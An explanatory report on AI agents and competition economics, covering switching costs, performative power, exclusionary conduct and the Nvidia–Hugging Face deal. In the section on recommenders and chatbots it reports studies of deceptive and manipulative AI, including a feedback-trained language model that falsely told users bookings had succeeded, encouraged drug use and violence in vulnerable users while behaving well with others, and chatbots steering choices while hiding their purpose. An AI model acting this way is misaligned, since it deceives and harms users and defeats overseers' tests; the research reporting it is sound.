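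The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, makes the fullest case for concern in its report "New Gateway, Same Gatekeepers" (November 2026). As the institute's Colville and von Thun summarise it, an agent could become the one place where a person shops, reads the news and deals with public services. Companies that already own phones, browsers and email services can put their agents in front of enormous numbers of people, and the agents' memory and connected accounts then keep those people from leaving. Colville counts 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products that the companies' assistants can draw on. This is strong evidence of reach but weaker evidence of lock-in, because a person who gets an agent with a new phone may never use it. Von Thun accepts that the market for agents is still competitive, but argues that governments should act before that changes.

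France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, shares some of these worries. In *AI agents*, it warns that stored histories make changing agents "costly and difficult", and reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together hold more than 84 per cent of the market. That figure is from May 2026, before Muse and Dots existed, so it isn't evidence of how strongly the new agents lock in their users. The summary of the full opinion, *Avis 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), adds that people often use several agents at once. This weakens lock-in, as it did for MySpace, although technical limits on moving data and connecting services make using several agents harder.

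Network effects seem weaker for agents than for social networks, since one person's agent works about as well whether or not their friends have the same one. Popular agents could attract more connections to outside services, but a shared standard reduces that advantage. Anthropic introduced one, the Model Context Protocol, in 2024, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft now support it. A developer can therefore build one connection that works with several assistants, as Business Standard explains in *How AI agent marketplaces could become the app stores*. BEREC, the body of European telecoms regulators, thinks such protocols could make switching easier but could also strengthen whoever controls the assistant people talk to, according to InfoCom's *Ο BEREC εντοπίζει κινδύνους για το ανοιχτό διαδίκτυο από την AI* (2026). The data that users generate may also improve the underlying models, which matters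 more for whether frontier AI tends towards monopoly.

### Can AI make leaving easier?

An agent consists of a model and the software around it, and the two can come from different suppliers. *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated* (FitzGerald, 2026) describes OpenClaw, an open-source agent that keeps the user's memory and preferences on the user's own device and manages connections from there. Users can switch from one company's model to another with a one-line command without losing any of this stored information. OpenClaw shows that lock-in to a model is a design choice, but most people may not choose an agent they have to install and maintain themselves when Meta offers one that takes a minute to set up.

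Businesses have more to move than individuals do. According to the consultancy Fideres, a company builds workflows, connectors and custom agents around one model and trains staff to use them. Fideres also says AI might become good enough to convert all of this to another supplier's system. Switching could become easier for individuals too. A new agent with access to a person's email and calendar could work out much of the information the old one had, and the user could ask the old one to write down the rest.

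Suppose moving to a new AI agent takes ten hours, and the user values each hour at $20. The switching cost is $200, and the current supplier can overcharge by almost that much in total before the user leaves. If AI cuts the work to one hour, the limit falls to $20. In Farrell and Klemperer's model, the discount offered to new customers shrinks by the same amount, so easier switching might also mean fewer agents are offered for free.

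This works only if the old supplier releases the data and the new agent can use the same services. A company can refuse to export an agent's memory, or export it in a form of little use. Portability laws could help, as they did when they required American phone companies to let customers keep their numbers. Goodman (2026) discusses this precedent in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*. But data portability would not give the new agent access to a shop that admits only its partners' agents.

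There is little evidence on how often people switch. Fideres reports that Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI in businesses' use of models through direct software connections, so OpenAI's early lead there did not lock in the market. But much of that change could have come from new customers rather than from old ones leaving. For personal agents, downloads and market shares don't show how many people leave, and by early December 2026 even Muse's first users had less than three months of memory to lose. The most useful figure would be the share of people with a year or more of history who leave when their agent gets worse or a rival gets clearly better. High switching rates before users have that much history would be weak evidence against lock-in, because the theory predicts that companies will compete fiercely for new customers whether or not those customers later become captive.

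## How platforms and learning systems change the people they serve

Customers who are locked in to a platform have little protection when its owner changes the algorithm. Such changes can alter what people watch, buy and believe, and a company that earns its money by predicting behaviour may profit from altering it. A video site that wants to predict more accurately what its viewers will watch can study them more closely, or it can steer them into habits that are easier to predict. Steering means changing people's behaviour to suit the firm or system. A program that learns from data can end up steering people without anyone planning it, and much of the same mathematics applies to steering by firms and by learning programs.

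### Predictions that change the outcome

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was hopeless, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call this effect performativity. It can make a prediction come true, as when a site predicts that someone will like a video and they watch it because the site put it at the top of the page. It can also make a prediction fail, as when drivers fill a road because a traffic app predicted it would be clear.

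In the 1950s Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that a published forecast can be right even when people react to it, if the outcome stays within fixed limits and never jumps when the forecast changes slightly. Suppose the delay on a bridge, in minutes, is 30 minus half the delay that an app predicts. A forecast of 30 keeps so many drivers away that the delay is only 15, but a forecast of 20 produces a delay of 20. If the app always published the latest delay as its next forecast, its forecasts would go from 15 to 22.5 to 18.75 and gradually approach 20. If drivers reacted more strongly, so that each predicted minute cut the delay by a full minute, the forecasts would swing back and forth for ever.

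Juan Perdomo and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning in 2020. They showed that if people react weakly enough to each new version of a model, a company that keeps retraining it on fresh data will settle on one version, though not necessarily the best one available.

### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, turned this into a measure of how much a firm can change people. Let z(u) be the data on person u at present, such as hours spent watching news, and let z_f(u) be what those data would be if the firm adopted algorithm f. For N people, performative power is

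P = the largest value, over all available f, of (1/N) × Σ E[distance between z(u) and z_f(u)]

where E is an average over chance. In words, it is the largest average change in people's data that any algorithm open to the firm could cause.

Take a video platform with four viewers and two possible changes to its home page. The table gives each viewer's weekly hours of news.

| Viewer | Now | News at the top | News buried |
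|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Ben | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Chloe | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Dan | 8 | 8 | 4 |

Putting news at the top changes viewing by 3, 2, 1 and 0 hours, an average of 1.5. Burying it changes viewing by 1, 3, 4 and 4 hours, an average of 3, so the platform's performative power is 3 hours a week. The formula counts the size of each change, so increases and decreases don't cancel out. If the platform could give each viewer a different page, it would put news at the top for Ana and bury it for the others, and its power would rise to 3.5 hours a week.

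This calculation uses no prices and doesn't require defining the platform's market, so it can be used where the Lerner index cannot. But the result depends heavily on which people, data and possible algorithms the analyst chooses to include.

### Learning and steering

Let R(φ, θ) be the average error of a model θ when it makes predictions about people as they are under another model, φ. Once the firm puts θ into use, people react to it, and its actual error is R(θ, θ), which researchers call its performative risk, PR(θ). This splits into two parts:

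PR(θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)]

The first part is the error on people as they are now, which a firm reduces by learning. The part in brackets is the change in error that comes from people changing, which a firm reduces by steering them.

Suppose the platform makes one prediction of weekly news viewing for all four viewers and arranges its page to match. A middling prediction leaves the page unchanged, a high one puts news at the top, and a low one puts it near the bottom. On today's data, the best prediction is 5 hours, which is wrong by 2 hours on average. A prediction of 6.5 hours has an average error of 2.25 hours on the same data. But if the platform predicts 6.5, it moves news to the top, the four viewers then watch 5, 6, 7 and 8 hours, and the average error falls to 1 hour. The formula gives 1 = 2.25 + (1 − 2.25), where 2.25 is the error on today's data and (1 − 2.25) is the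 change in error caused by rearranging the page.

If the platform predicted 1.5 and so made news hard to find, its error would also end up at 1. A platform that aims only for accuracy does equally well whether viewers watch a lot of news or a little, as long as they become more alike. A platform that predicts 5 also couldn't learn from its own data that it could do better, because retraining on the same four viewers would produce 5 again.

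Hardt and colleagues proved that performative power limits the gain from steering. If a firm picks the model that does best on data it has already collected, then

PR(learned model) ≤ PR(best possible model) + 4 × L × P

where L is the most the error can change when a person's data change by one unit. The 4 arises because every algorithm's effect is within P of the present, so any two algorithms' effects are within 2P of each other, and the proof makes that comparison twice. For the video platform L is 1, since an extra hour of viewing changes the error by an hour at most, and the limit is 12 hours. Steering actually gains it only 1. The bound is therefore loose, and it is most informative when P is close to zero.

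The more performative power a firm has, the more it can change the people it serves, much as a town's only hospital has more control over its prices than a wheat farmer, who has to take the going price. A firm with no performative power has to take people as they are.

### Monopoly, personalisation and competition

To see what gives a firm this power, Hardt and colleagues used a model in which people change themselves to pass a firm's test. Imagine a video site that recommends only videos above a certain length. A recommendation is worth 100 dollars to a video maker, and the best alternative, perhaps another site, is worth 70. The maker will then spend up to 30 dollars on making the video longer. In general,

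P ≤ 2 × K × (value of the service − value of the best alternative)

where K is the most change that a dollar can buy. If a dollar buys at most one minute, the limit is 60 minutes, because a maker who has already gone 30 minutes in one direction could at most go back and then 30 minutes in the other. With no alternative at all, the limit would be 200 minutes. A monopolist that anticipates how people will adapt sets a higher bar than one that doesn't, and some people then spend everything they gain from the service on qualifying for it.

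A single standard for video length changes the behaviour only of creators whose videos fall slightly short of it. Those whose videos are already long enough don't need to do anything, and those far below the standard won't bother. Personalisation increases performative power because a site that could set a separate standard for each creator could push all of them as far as they were willing to go.

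If a second site is a perfect substitute for the first, makers go to whichever has the lower standard. Each site profits from accepting good videos and loses from accepting bad ones, so the two undercut each other's standards until neither can go lower without losing money. If one then raises its standard, its makers leave for the other site instead of changing their videos. Neither site can affect anyone without losing money, so P is zero. Economists have long had a similar result for prices, in which two sellers of identical goods are enough to push the price down to cost.

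This result depends on people being able to leave freely, and anything that made switching harder would restore some of each firm's power. Even when they can leave, makers may still be lengthening their videos to meet the standard that both sites share. If the two sites agreed to raise that standard together, they would have a monopolist's power.

### Measuring a search engine's power

Performative power is the largest effect of any available algorithm, so the measured effect of any one change is a lower bound on it. Hardt and colleagues applied this to the order in which a page displays its content, using figures from a study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam. The study compared advertisements whose scores were so close that either could have come first. The top position added 0.0048 clicks each time an advertisement appeared, an increase of 21 per cent over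 what the second position usually received. The argument assumes that what one person sees doesn't influence what another person clicks.

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) reports an experiment prompted by the European Commission's case against Google for favouring its own shopping service in search results. The researchers wrote a browser extension that rearranged search pages at random before the user saw them, with a delay of about 40 milliseconds. Over five months, 85 volunteers made 56,971 clicks, almost all of them on Google.

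In Google's own order, the first ordinary result got 43 per cent of clicks. When the extension moved that result down one place, its share fell to 24 per cent, which cut its traffic by 44 per cent. Moving it down two places cut its traffic by more than half. On pages with a shopping box, a one-place drop and the advertisements and boxes above the result together cut its traffic by 66 per cent. Whichever result came first got the most clicks, but Google's own first choice got more clicks in that position than the alternatives did. Users were following the order of the page, but Google's order also reflected what they wanted.

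Mendler-Dünner and colleagues then estimated how much of a rival shopping site's traffic Google could redirect. They supposed that 80 per cent of the site's visitors came from Google, close to the figure in the Commission's decision, and that 70 per cent of those came while the site was among the top two results. They also reduced the 66 per cent effect by a fifth, to allow for the second position:

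0.8 × 0.7 × (0.8 × 0.66) ≈ 0.30

By this rough estimate, Google could redirect about 30 per cent of the site's traffic. Two of the inputs are assumptions, and the 66 per cent comes from the 3.2 per cent of clicks made on pages with a shopping box. The volunteers were also people the researchers had contacted themselves. But the Commission had found that a drop of two places had a similar effect among British users, which makes the basic result more credible.

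The calculation also shows that a search engine can have control over its users without being dominant. The position effect seemed even larger on Bing than on Google, though the Bing estimate came from only about 600 searches. A search engine that sent the shopping site 5 per cent of its visitors could have the same control over their clicks and still redirect less than 2 per cent of the site's traffic.

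### Learning systems that change their own inputs

In the cases so far, a firm decided whether to steer its users. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, asked when a learning system would start steering users even though its designers meant it only to predict. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system's own behaviour causes in the data it receives. A news recommender can cause it by changing readers' interests or by driving away readers who are hard to predict, and either change can improve its score. The recommender learns to make such changes only if its training rewards them. If it learns from one click at a time, its training may never reflect the later benefit.

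Krueger and colleagues built two simple tests in which a learner could do better later by doing worse now. In the first, it had to predict two random numbers that averaged zero, so the best prediction for both was zero. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one, the other stopped varying in the next round and became easy to predict. The second was a prisoner's dilemma that the learner played against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point in the current round and raised it by one point in the next, so cooperation represented changing the environment to benefit later. The learner was supposed to optimise only for the current round, so the intended behaviour was always to defect, even though this scored −0.5 a round and constant cooperation scored 0.

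Ordinary learners passed both tests, but many failed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs a group of learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that had been cooperating was in a better environment, so it scored higher and got copied. The scoring rule had not changed, and no individual learner was looking ahead. Competition between firms can similarly spread profitable practices, whether or not any manager understands why they are profitable.

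Even without this layer of selection, a common method called Q-learning failed the prisoner's dilemma in three of five runs, and the learners kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. They usually repeated their last move, so they mostly saw cooperation follow cooperation, which scored 0, and defection follow defection, which scored −0.5. This made defecting look no better than cooperating.

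The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment, so that when a learner improves one copy, another learner gets the benefit. This reduced bad behaviour in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary learners. It didn't work in a simulated news service, where population-based training made the recommender more accurate but also changed readers' interests faster and further. The simulation had built-in rules for how recommendations changed readers, so it is evidence about training methods, not about how large the effect would be on real people.

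### Recommenders and chatbots

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested recommenders on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. A recommender trained to maximise long-run engagement pulled users' tastes towards a single point. One that considered only the next click did the same to a lesser degree, so optimising for the short term reduces steering but doesn't prevent it. They noted that nobody had yet measured how much real recommenders influence users' tastes in unwanted ways.

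*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable. Party allegiance and hostility between the parties didn't change measurably. The algorithm promoted conservative posts, but the experiment can't show whether anyone at X intended the effect on opinions.

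Switching the algorithm off did not reverse these changes. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and that users kept following them afterwards. This persistence may explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no political effect. It is also a problem for the simplest version of performative prediction, in which the same algorithm always produces the same behaviour, whatever people saw before.

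Users of social networks also influence one another, so tests that treat them separately can miss part of a platform's power. *Platform-Induced Coordination* (2026) models a platform that chooses who sees whom. In the model, showing people more about the users most inclined to act increases collective action, and showing them more about the least inclined reduces it.

Chatbots can steer people by what they say as well as by what they list first. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were "sponsored". Of those who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, 22.4 per cent chose a sponsored book, barely more than chance. With a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8 per cent did. When the chatbot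 was told to persuade people, the figure rose to 61.2 per cent. Warning people and labelling the books lowered it only to 55.5 per cent, a drop that could have been chance. When the chatbot was told to hide its purpose, 40.7 per cent still chose a sponsored book, and fewer than one person in six reported noticing any bias.

The persuasive instructions alone changed at least 34 of every 100 choices, by the same reasoning used for search results. But the stakes were low. About two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to the book they had chosen, and people who care so little which book they get are probably easier to persuade than people choosing a mortgage.

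The researchers in that experiment told the chatbots what to promote, but Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave no such instruction in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small language model to earn approval from simulated users, and it learned to tell people that bookings had succeeded when they had failed. In conversations modelled on therapy, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who would reward this. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved well with everyone else. A test on typical users would miss this behaviour, which is a harmful form of the personalisation that raises performative power in Hardt and colleagues' model. Adding safety training did little to stop the behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety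 tests. Using another model to filter the training data helped more, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

Simulated users may be much easier to manipulate than real ones. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) classifies 18.3 per cent of turns in real conversations as successful steering and 24.6 per cent as failed attempts. Steering was more common with newer models. But the definition of steering includes helpful suggestions that the user takes up, so these figures measure how often a chatbot takes the lead, not how often it manipulates the user.

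### Intent and harm

A firm or an AI system can steer people without intending to. The definition of performative power does not include intent, and the learners that failed Krueger and colleagues' tests had only a few numbers to represent the people or environments they were changing. The comparison between a dominant firm and a learning system is strong here because, in both cases, influence over people and a reward for using it can be enough for steering to happen. This helps regulators, who can measure the effect without having to prove intent.

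The measure also doesn't show whether a change is good or bad. A collision alarm that works well changes drivers' behaviour and so prevents the collisions it predicts. Hardt and colleagues describe performative power as potential for harm and say that showing actual harm requires further argument. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) proposes rating a system separately for the strength of its influence and for how good or bad the results are.

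The second rating is much harder to obtain. Carroll and colleagues suggest comparing people with who they would have become if the recommender had picked items at random. If a viewer would now give a system's recommended videos 8 out of 10, but would have given them only 3 had she been shown random videos, the system may have changed her tastes to suit its videos. But someone who came to love opera through good recommendations would give the same scores. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will flag some harmless changes, and use it to decide which systems deserve a closer look.

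The comparison between AI and a dominant firm is weakest on competition. In Hardt and colleagues' model, people know what each firm demands of them and leave for the one that demands less. Most shoppers in Salvi and colleagues' experiment didn't notice that the chatbot was steering them, and people who don't notice have no reason to leave. Two companies with equally good chatbots could therefore each have a great deal of performative power even if neither could raise its price.

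## How dominant firms keep rivals out

Customers can leave a dominant firm only if they have an alternative. Exclusion is conduct that keeps rivals out or weakens them by means other than a better or cheaper product. It is hard to identify because the same act can improve a product and shut out rivals. A company that builds a browser into its operating system saves its users some trouble but leaves other browser makers with fewer potential customers.

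### Raising rivals' costs

The best-known form of exclusion is predatory pricing, in which a firm sells below cost until its rivals give up and then raises its prices. This is usually a poor plan because the dominant firm sells the most units and so loses the most money, and new rivals may appear when prices go back up. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, described a cheaper method. If a firm can raise its rivals' costs, they sell less and charge more, and it profits immediately even if none of them closes.

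Suppose a dominant firm persuades the government to adopt a product standard that adds 4 dollars to the cost of each unit its small rivals make and 1 dollar to its own. If the firm keeps its output the same, the market price rises by about

price rise = (increase in rivals' marginal cost) / (1 + E / (F × (1 − s)))

where s, E and F are the dominant firm's share, the elasticity of market demand and the small firms' response to price, as in Landes and Posner's formula. If s is one half, E is 1 and F is 2, the price rises by 2 dollars. The firm earns an extra dollar on every unit, and its customers pay for it. It would lose money if the standard cost it more than 2 dollars a unit, or if customers could easily do without the product, because a large E means that the price hardly moves.

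Salop and Scheffman cite the economist Oliver Williamson's argument that an industry-wide wage agreement raised costs more for small firms that relied on labour than for large ones that relied on machines. *Exclusion and Antitrust* gives a cruder example from 1914, when Alcoa allegedly made contracts with electric utilities to stop them supplying other aluminium producers, even though it bought no electricity from them itself.

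Ordinary competition also raises rivals' costs, which is a problem for the theory. Rivals may have to match a good advertising campaign, or pay more to keep engineers whom a successful firm wants to hire. Liebeler, a critic of the theory, pointed out that by the 1980s American courts no longer accepted injury to a competitor as enough to prove an antitrust violation. Salop and Scheffman's own test requires that the conduct be profitable for the dominant firm, injure its competitors and leave consumers worse off.

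### Exclusive deals and paid defaults

A monopolist can also ask its customers to promise not to buy from anyone else. In 1956 two Chicago scholars, Aaron Director and Edward Levi, argued that this would cost the monopolist too much. Customers lose more from monopoly pricing than the monopolist gains, because the higher price prevents some sales. Suppose that keeping out a cheaper rival would cost each of 100 customers 14 and earn the monopolist 10 per customer. The monopolist would have to pay customers 1,400 in compensation to protect a gain of 1,000.

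Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991) replied in *Naked Exclusion* that the monopolist doesn't need to compensate every customer. Suppose the rival can't cover its costs once 90 of the 100 customers have signed. The monopolist pays 70 of them 14 each, or 980 in total. The remaining 30 know it would pay another 20 of them the same amount if necessary, because that would cost 280 and it stands to earn 300 from the 30. Holding out wouldn't keep the rival in the market, so they sign without payment. If all the customers have to decide at once, the monopolist may not have to pay anyone, because a customer who expects the others to sign gains nothing by refusing.

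This works on customers who are numerous and can't coordinate. A buyer large enough to keep a rival in business by itself can still demand full compensation. *Exclusive Contracts with Cournot Competition* (Johansen and Shaffer, 2020) identified a weak point in the Chicago argument, which assumes an all-out price war after the rival enters. If competition would be milder, the established firm has an extra reason to keep the rival out.

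Google's contracts for default placement are the most expensive known deals of this kind. A default is the option people get if they don't choose, such as the search engine already set in a new phone's browser. The US government sued Google, and after a trial Judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that the company had paid 26.3 billion dollars in 2021 to browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers, and about 20 billion to Apple alone in 2022. Roughly half of all American searches went through the defaults these contracts covered. Google had estimated that it would lose 60 to 80 per cent of its searches on Apple's devices if it were no longer the default there.

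Director and Levi would expect a large buyer like Apple to hold out for a high price, and Apple got one. But most of the harm from weaker competition in search falls on advertisers and people who search, and Google doesn't have to compensate them. Their argument is therefore little reassurance when the loss falls on people who didn't sign the contract.

Google's defence was that its partners chose the best search engine and that anyone could change the default. The judge agreed about the quality but still ruled that the contracts had unlawfully protected a monopoly. A field experiment that Hunt Allcott and colleagues published in 2025 partly supports both sides. When they made people choose a search engine, the share of Microsoft's Bing rose by only about one percentage point. But when they paid people to use Bing for two weeks, a third preferred to keep using it. Most people seem to want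 Google, some of them because they have never seriously tried anything else.

### Tying and the single monopoly profit

Tying means selling one product only to customers who also take another, and bundling means selling the two as a package. Chicago scholars argued that a monopolist can't make extra money this way. Suppose customers will pay up to 150 for an operating system and a browser together, and nothing for either alone. A browser costs 10 to supply, competition keeps its price at 10, and another copy of the operating system costs nothing to supply. The monopolist can charge 140 for the operating system. If it makes customers buy its own browser too, for 40, they will pay only 110 for the operating system. It takes in 150, spends 10 on the browser and keeps 140, the same as before.

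Only one monopoly profit is available, and the monopolist can collect all of it through the operating system. If another company's browser raises the value of the pair to 155, the monopolist can charge 145 for the operating system, so it should welcome good browsers from other companies. On this view, a firm that ties the two products must have some other reason, such as lower costs or a product that works better as a whole.

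In 1990 the economist Michael Whinston showed that the effect of tying a second product to a monopoly product depends on who else buys the second product. Suppose 100 people use a monopolist's operating system and 50 others use browsers on other devices. A rival browser company earns 8 per customer and has fixed costs of 1,000. With all 150 customers it earns 1,200 and survives. If the monopolist ties its own browser to the operating system and the rival loses those 100 customers, the rival earns 400 and closes. The monopolist can then charge the other 50 a monopoly price. The threat of tying is most credible when the tie is hard to undo, for instance because engineers have merged the two programs.

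A tie can also protect the original monopoly, as Dennis Carlton and Michael Waldman showed in 2002. Shutting out the better browser costs the monopolist 5 per customer. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that this browser will make the operating system easy to replace, and so wipe out the profit of 145, the expected loss is 14.50, and it makes sense to pay 5 to avoid it.

Microsoft's treatment of Netscape fits this second theory well. In the 1990s most programs ran only on Windows, which kept people using it. Netscape's Navigator browser threatened Windows because developers might one day write programs for the browser instead, and those would run on any operating system. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson found in 1999 that Microsoft had built Internet Explorer into Windows, forbidden computer makers to remove it, and given internet providers such as AOL a place on the Windows desktop in return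 for limiting their promotion of Navigator. Microsoft charged nothing for Internet Explorer, so its effort is hard to explain as an attempt to profit from browsers.

Microsoft argued that building a browser into Windows made it a better product, and nearly every operating system now includes one. Judge Jackson accepted that Microsoft's free browser had helped consumers and pushed Netscape to improve its own. He also found too little evidence that Netscape's browser, Navigator, would already have brought real competition to Windows if Microsoft had not acted against it. The appeals court upheld the central finding of unlawful exclusion, but what consumers lost remains uncertain.

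### Self-preferencing

A platform engages in self-preferencing when it favours its own products over those of others who depend on it. Suppose an app store collects 3 dollars on each sale of an outside music service and would make 5 dollars on each sale of its own. It earns 2 dollars more on every sale it diverts to its own service. Chicago-school economists would reply that if the outside service is better, the store should let customers choose it and raise its fee. Self-preferencing therefore pays mainly when something prevents a higher fee, such as a regulation or the fear of driving developers away, or when the outside service might eventually help customers leave the platform.

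Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and Alexander MacKay found in 2023 that Amazon's search results ranked its own brands above products with similar prices, ratings and other visible features. This is consistent with self-preferencing, although Amazon may know things about its products' quality that the researchers couldn't observe. Platforms point out that supermarkets also put their own brands at eye level, and that those brands are often cheaper.

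### Buying possible rivals

A dominant firm may be willing to pay more for a young company than anyone else would. Suppose a drug maker earns 100 from a medicine, and a start-up needs to spend 20 to finish a competing one. If the start-up succeeds, it will earn 40 and the drug maker's profit will fall to 30. The project is worth 20 to the start-up, but keeping it off the market is worth 70 to the drug maker, so the drug maker would buy it. If selling both medicines would bring in only 110, finishing the new one would add 10 at a cost of 20, so the drug maker would drop it.

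In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) looked for cases in which drug companies bought potential rivals' projects to shut them down. They followed more than 16,000 drug projects over about 25 years, including through changes of owner. They counted an acquisition as overlapping if the buyer already had or was developing a drug that treated the same kind of condition by the same mechanism. After acquisition, overlapping projects were 23.4 per cent less likely to continue than those whose buyers had nothing similar, although the two groups had developed at about the same rate before. The drop came mostly in markets with few competitors and where the buyer's own patent had years left to run.

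Cunningham and colleagues estimated the share of all deals in which the buyer killed the project by assuming that killed projects stop entirely and all other overlapping ones proceed normally. On that assumption, buyers killed the project in 23.4 per cent of overlapping deals. Somewhat under a quarter of all deals overlapped, so the share of all deals was 5.3 per cent, or 7.4 per cent in another version of the estimate. That is about 46 to 63 acquisitions a year. They also tested several innocent explanations. Buyers didn't seem to want the staff, since only 22 per cent of the inventors ended up working for them, and the projects hadn't been failing beforehand. Overlapping deals also clustered just below the price at which American law requires companies to notify the authorities.

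Whether technology firms do the same is disputed. Axel Gautier and Joe Lamesch studied 175 acquisitions that Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft made between 2015 and 2017. The buyers stopped offering most of the products under their original names, but Gautier and Lamesch identified only one possible killer acquisition. Software companies often buy a start-up for its programmers or code and close its product because they have built the useful parts into their own. Software also has no equivalent of a drug's mechanism that researchers could use to identify which products would have competed.

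But a purchase can remove a rival without discontinuing its product. Facebook bought Instagram in 2012 for about a billion dollars and built it into one of the world's largest social networks. If the purchase harmed competition, it did so by ending Instagram's independence, which a count of discontinued products would miss. The percentages from the drug industry shouldn't be applied to software, but the incentive in the drug maker's example can exist in any industry where a newcomer threatens a large profit.

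Limiting large firms' purchases of start-ups can also discourage people from starting companies, because many founders and investors do so hoping to sell them. Cunningham and colleagues call the overall effect on welfare ambiguous for this reason. However, a start-up that aims to be bought may choose projects that threaten a large firm over projects that people need more.

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

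Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. Nvidia gives the price as $12.93 billion and says that more than 18 million people use the site. Estrada (2026) calculates that the price is about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue, so Nvidia is evidently paying for Hugging Face's position in the industry. The worry is that Nvidia will use the site against other chip makers, not that it will close the site, since that would destroy what it is paying for.

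US Justice Department officials have asked whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia "a fundamental distribution point for AI", and how Nvidia might use it to harm rivals, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. A wider investigation has explored whether Nvidia offered larger allocations of chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment, which would be a form of tying. These accounts come from unnamed sources, and the department has not accused Nvidia of anything.

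In Europe the deal may be too small for automatic review. The European Commission normally examines a merger only if at least two of the companies each have more than 250 million euros of turnover in the EU, and Hugging Face's revenue is about 150 million dollars, as Bologa (2026) explains in *AI Antitrust*. Ten civil society groups have asked European authorities to investigate anyway. National authorities can sometimes refer smaller deals to the Commission, but Nvidia is challenging in court the referral of its purchase of the software company Run:ai. The Commission approved that purchase, so the case is only about the Commission's power to review it, according to CNA's *Nvidia takes EU antitrust regulators to court for probing AI startup Run:ai*. A ruling is due this month. France's competition authority said in July that a separate French investigation into Nvidia was almost complete,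 as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*.

Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will remain open to every model builder, will keep supporting other companies' chips and won't require anyone to use Nvidia's. This rules out outright tying. But Nvidia hasn't promised that new models will run as well, or as soon, on competitors' chips, and small differences in performance or timing could raise rivals' costs without breaking the pledge.

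The single-profit argument gives some reason to believe Nvidia's pledge to keep Hugging Face neutral. Free models make chips more valuable, much as good browsers make an operating system more valuable, so Nvidia gains if the site thrives. Developers could also take their models elsewhere if the site stopped being neutral. Nvidia says its money and engineers will make the site more reliable, and Ossowski (2026), in *Could NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face boost the EU's AI sovereignty?*, sees open models as a way for European companies and governments to rely less on foreign suppliers. The Netscape argument gives reason to doubt the pledge. Hugging Face's software can help developers move a model from one kind of chip to another, and the easier that becomes, the less Nvidia can charge. A regulator could test the pledge by measuring how quickly and how well new models work on each company's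 chips before and after the sale.

### Hiring the team instead of buying the company

In 2024 Microsoft hired nearly all the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, including its chief executive, and took a non-exclusive licence to its technology, but didn't buy the company. Such deals often fall outside merger notification rules, as Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) explains. Britain's competition authority decided it could review the Inflection deal as a merger, then cleared it because it found that Inflection's chatbot was a weak competitor. The European Commission reached no decision because it lacked jurisdiction.

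Larger deals have followed. In a letter to the US authorities, Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal cited Meta's $14.3 billion deal with Scale AI and Google's $2.4 billion deal with the coding start-up Windsurf. The Justice Department has reportedly examined whether Nvidia arranged its $20 billion deal with the chip designer Groq to avoid a merger review (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). No authority has found that Nvidia did so.

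One good defence of these deals is that workers' ability to leave for a better offer limits monopsony, and a law that stopped large firms from hiring would hold down researchers' pay. But a firm that hires researchers one at a time has to outbid the start-up for each one. When it hires the whole team, takes a licence and pays the investors, the start-up's owners have agreed to stop competing, and the effect on rivals can be the same as that of a purchase. A review that applied only to such combined deals would not restrict ordinary hiring.

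### Assistants bundled with office software, phones and messaging

Microsoft has built its Copilot assistant into the office programs that many companies already use. Suppose a company values Copilot at 12 dollars a month per employee and an outside assistant at 20, and each costs 10 to run. If both were sold separately at cost, the company would choose the outside one. Once Copilot comes with the office programs, the outside assistant adds only 8 dollars of value and still costs at least 10. The company therefore stays with Copilot, even though it values the outside assistant more, unless it can drop Copilot and get enough money back to make switching worthwhile.

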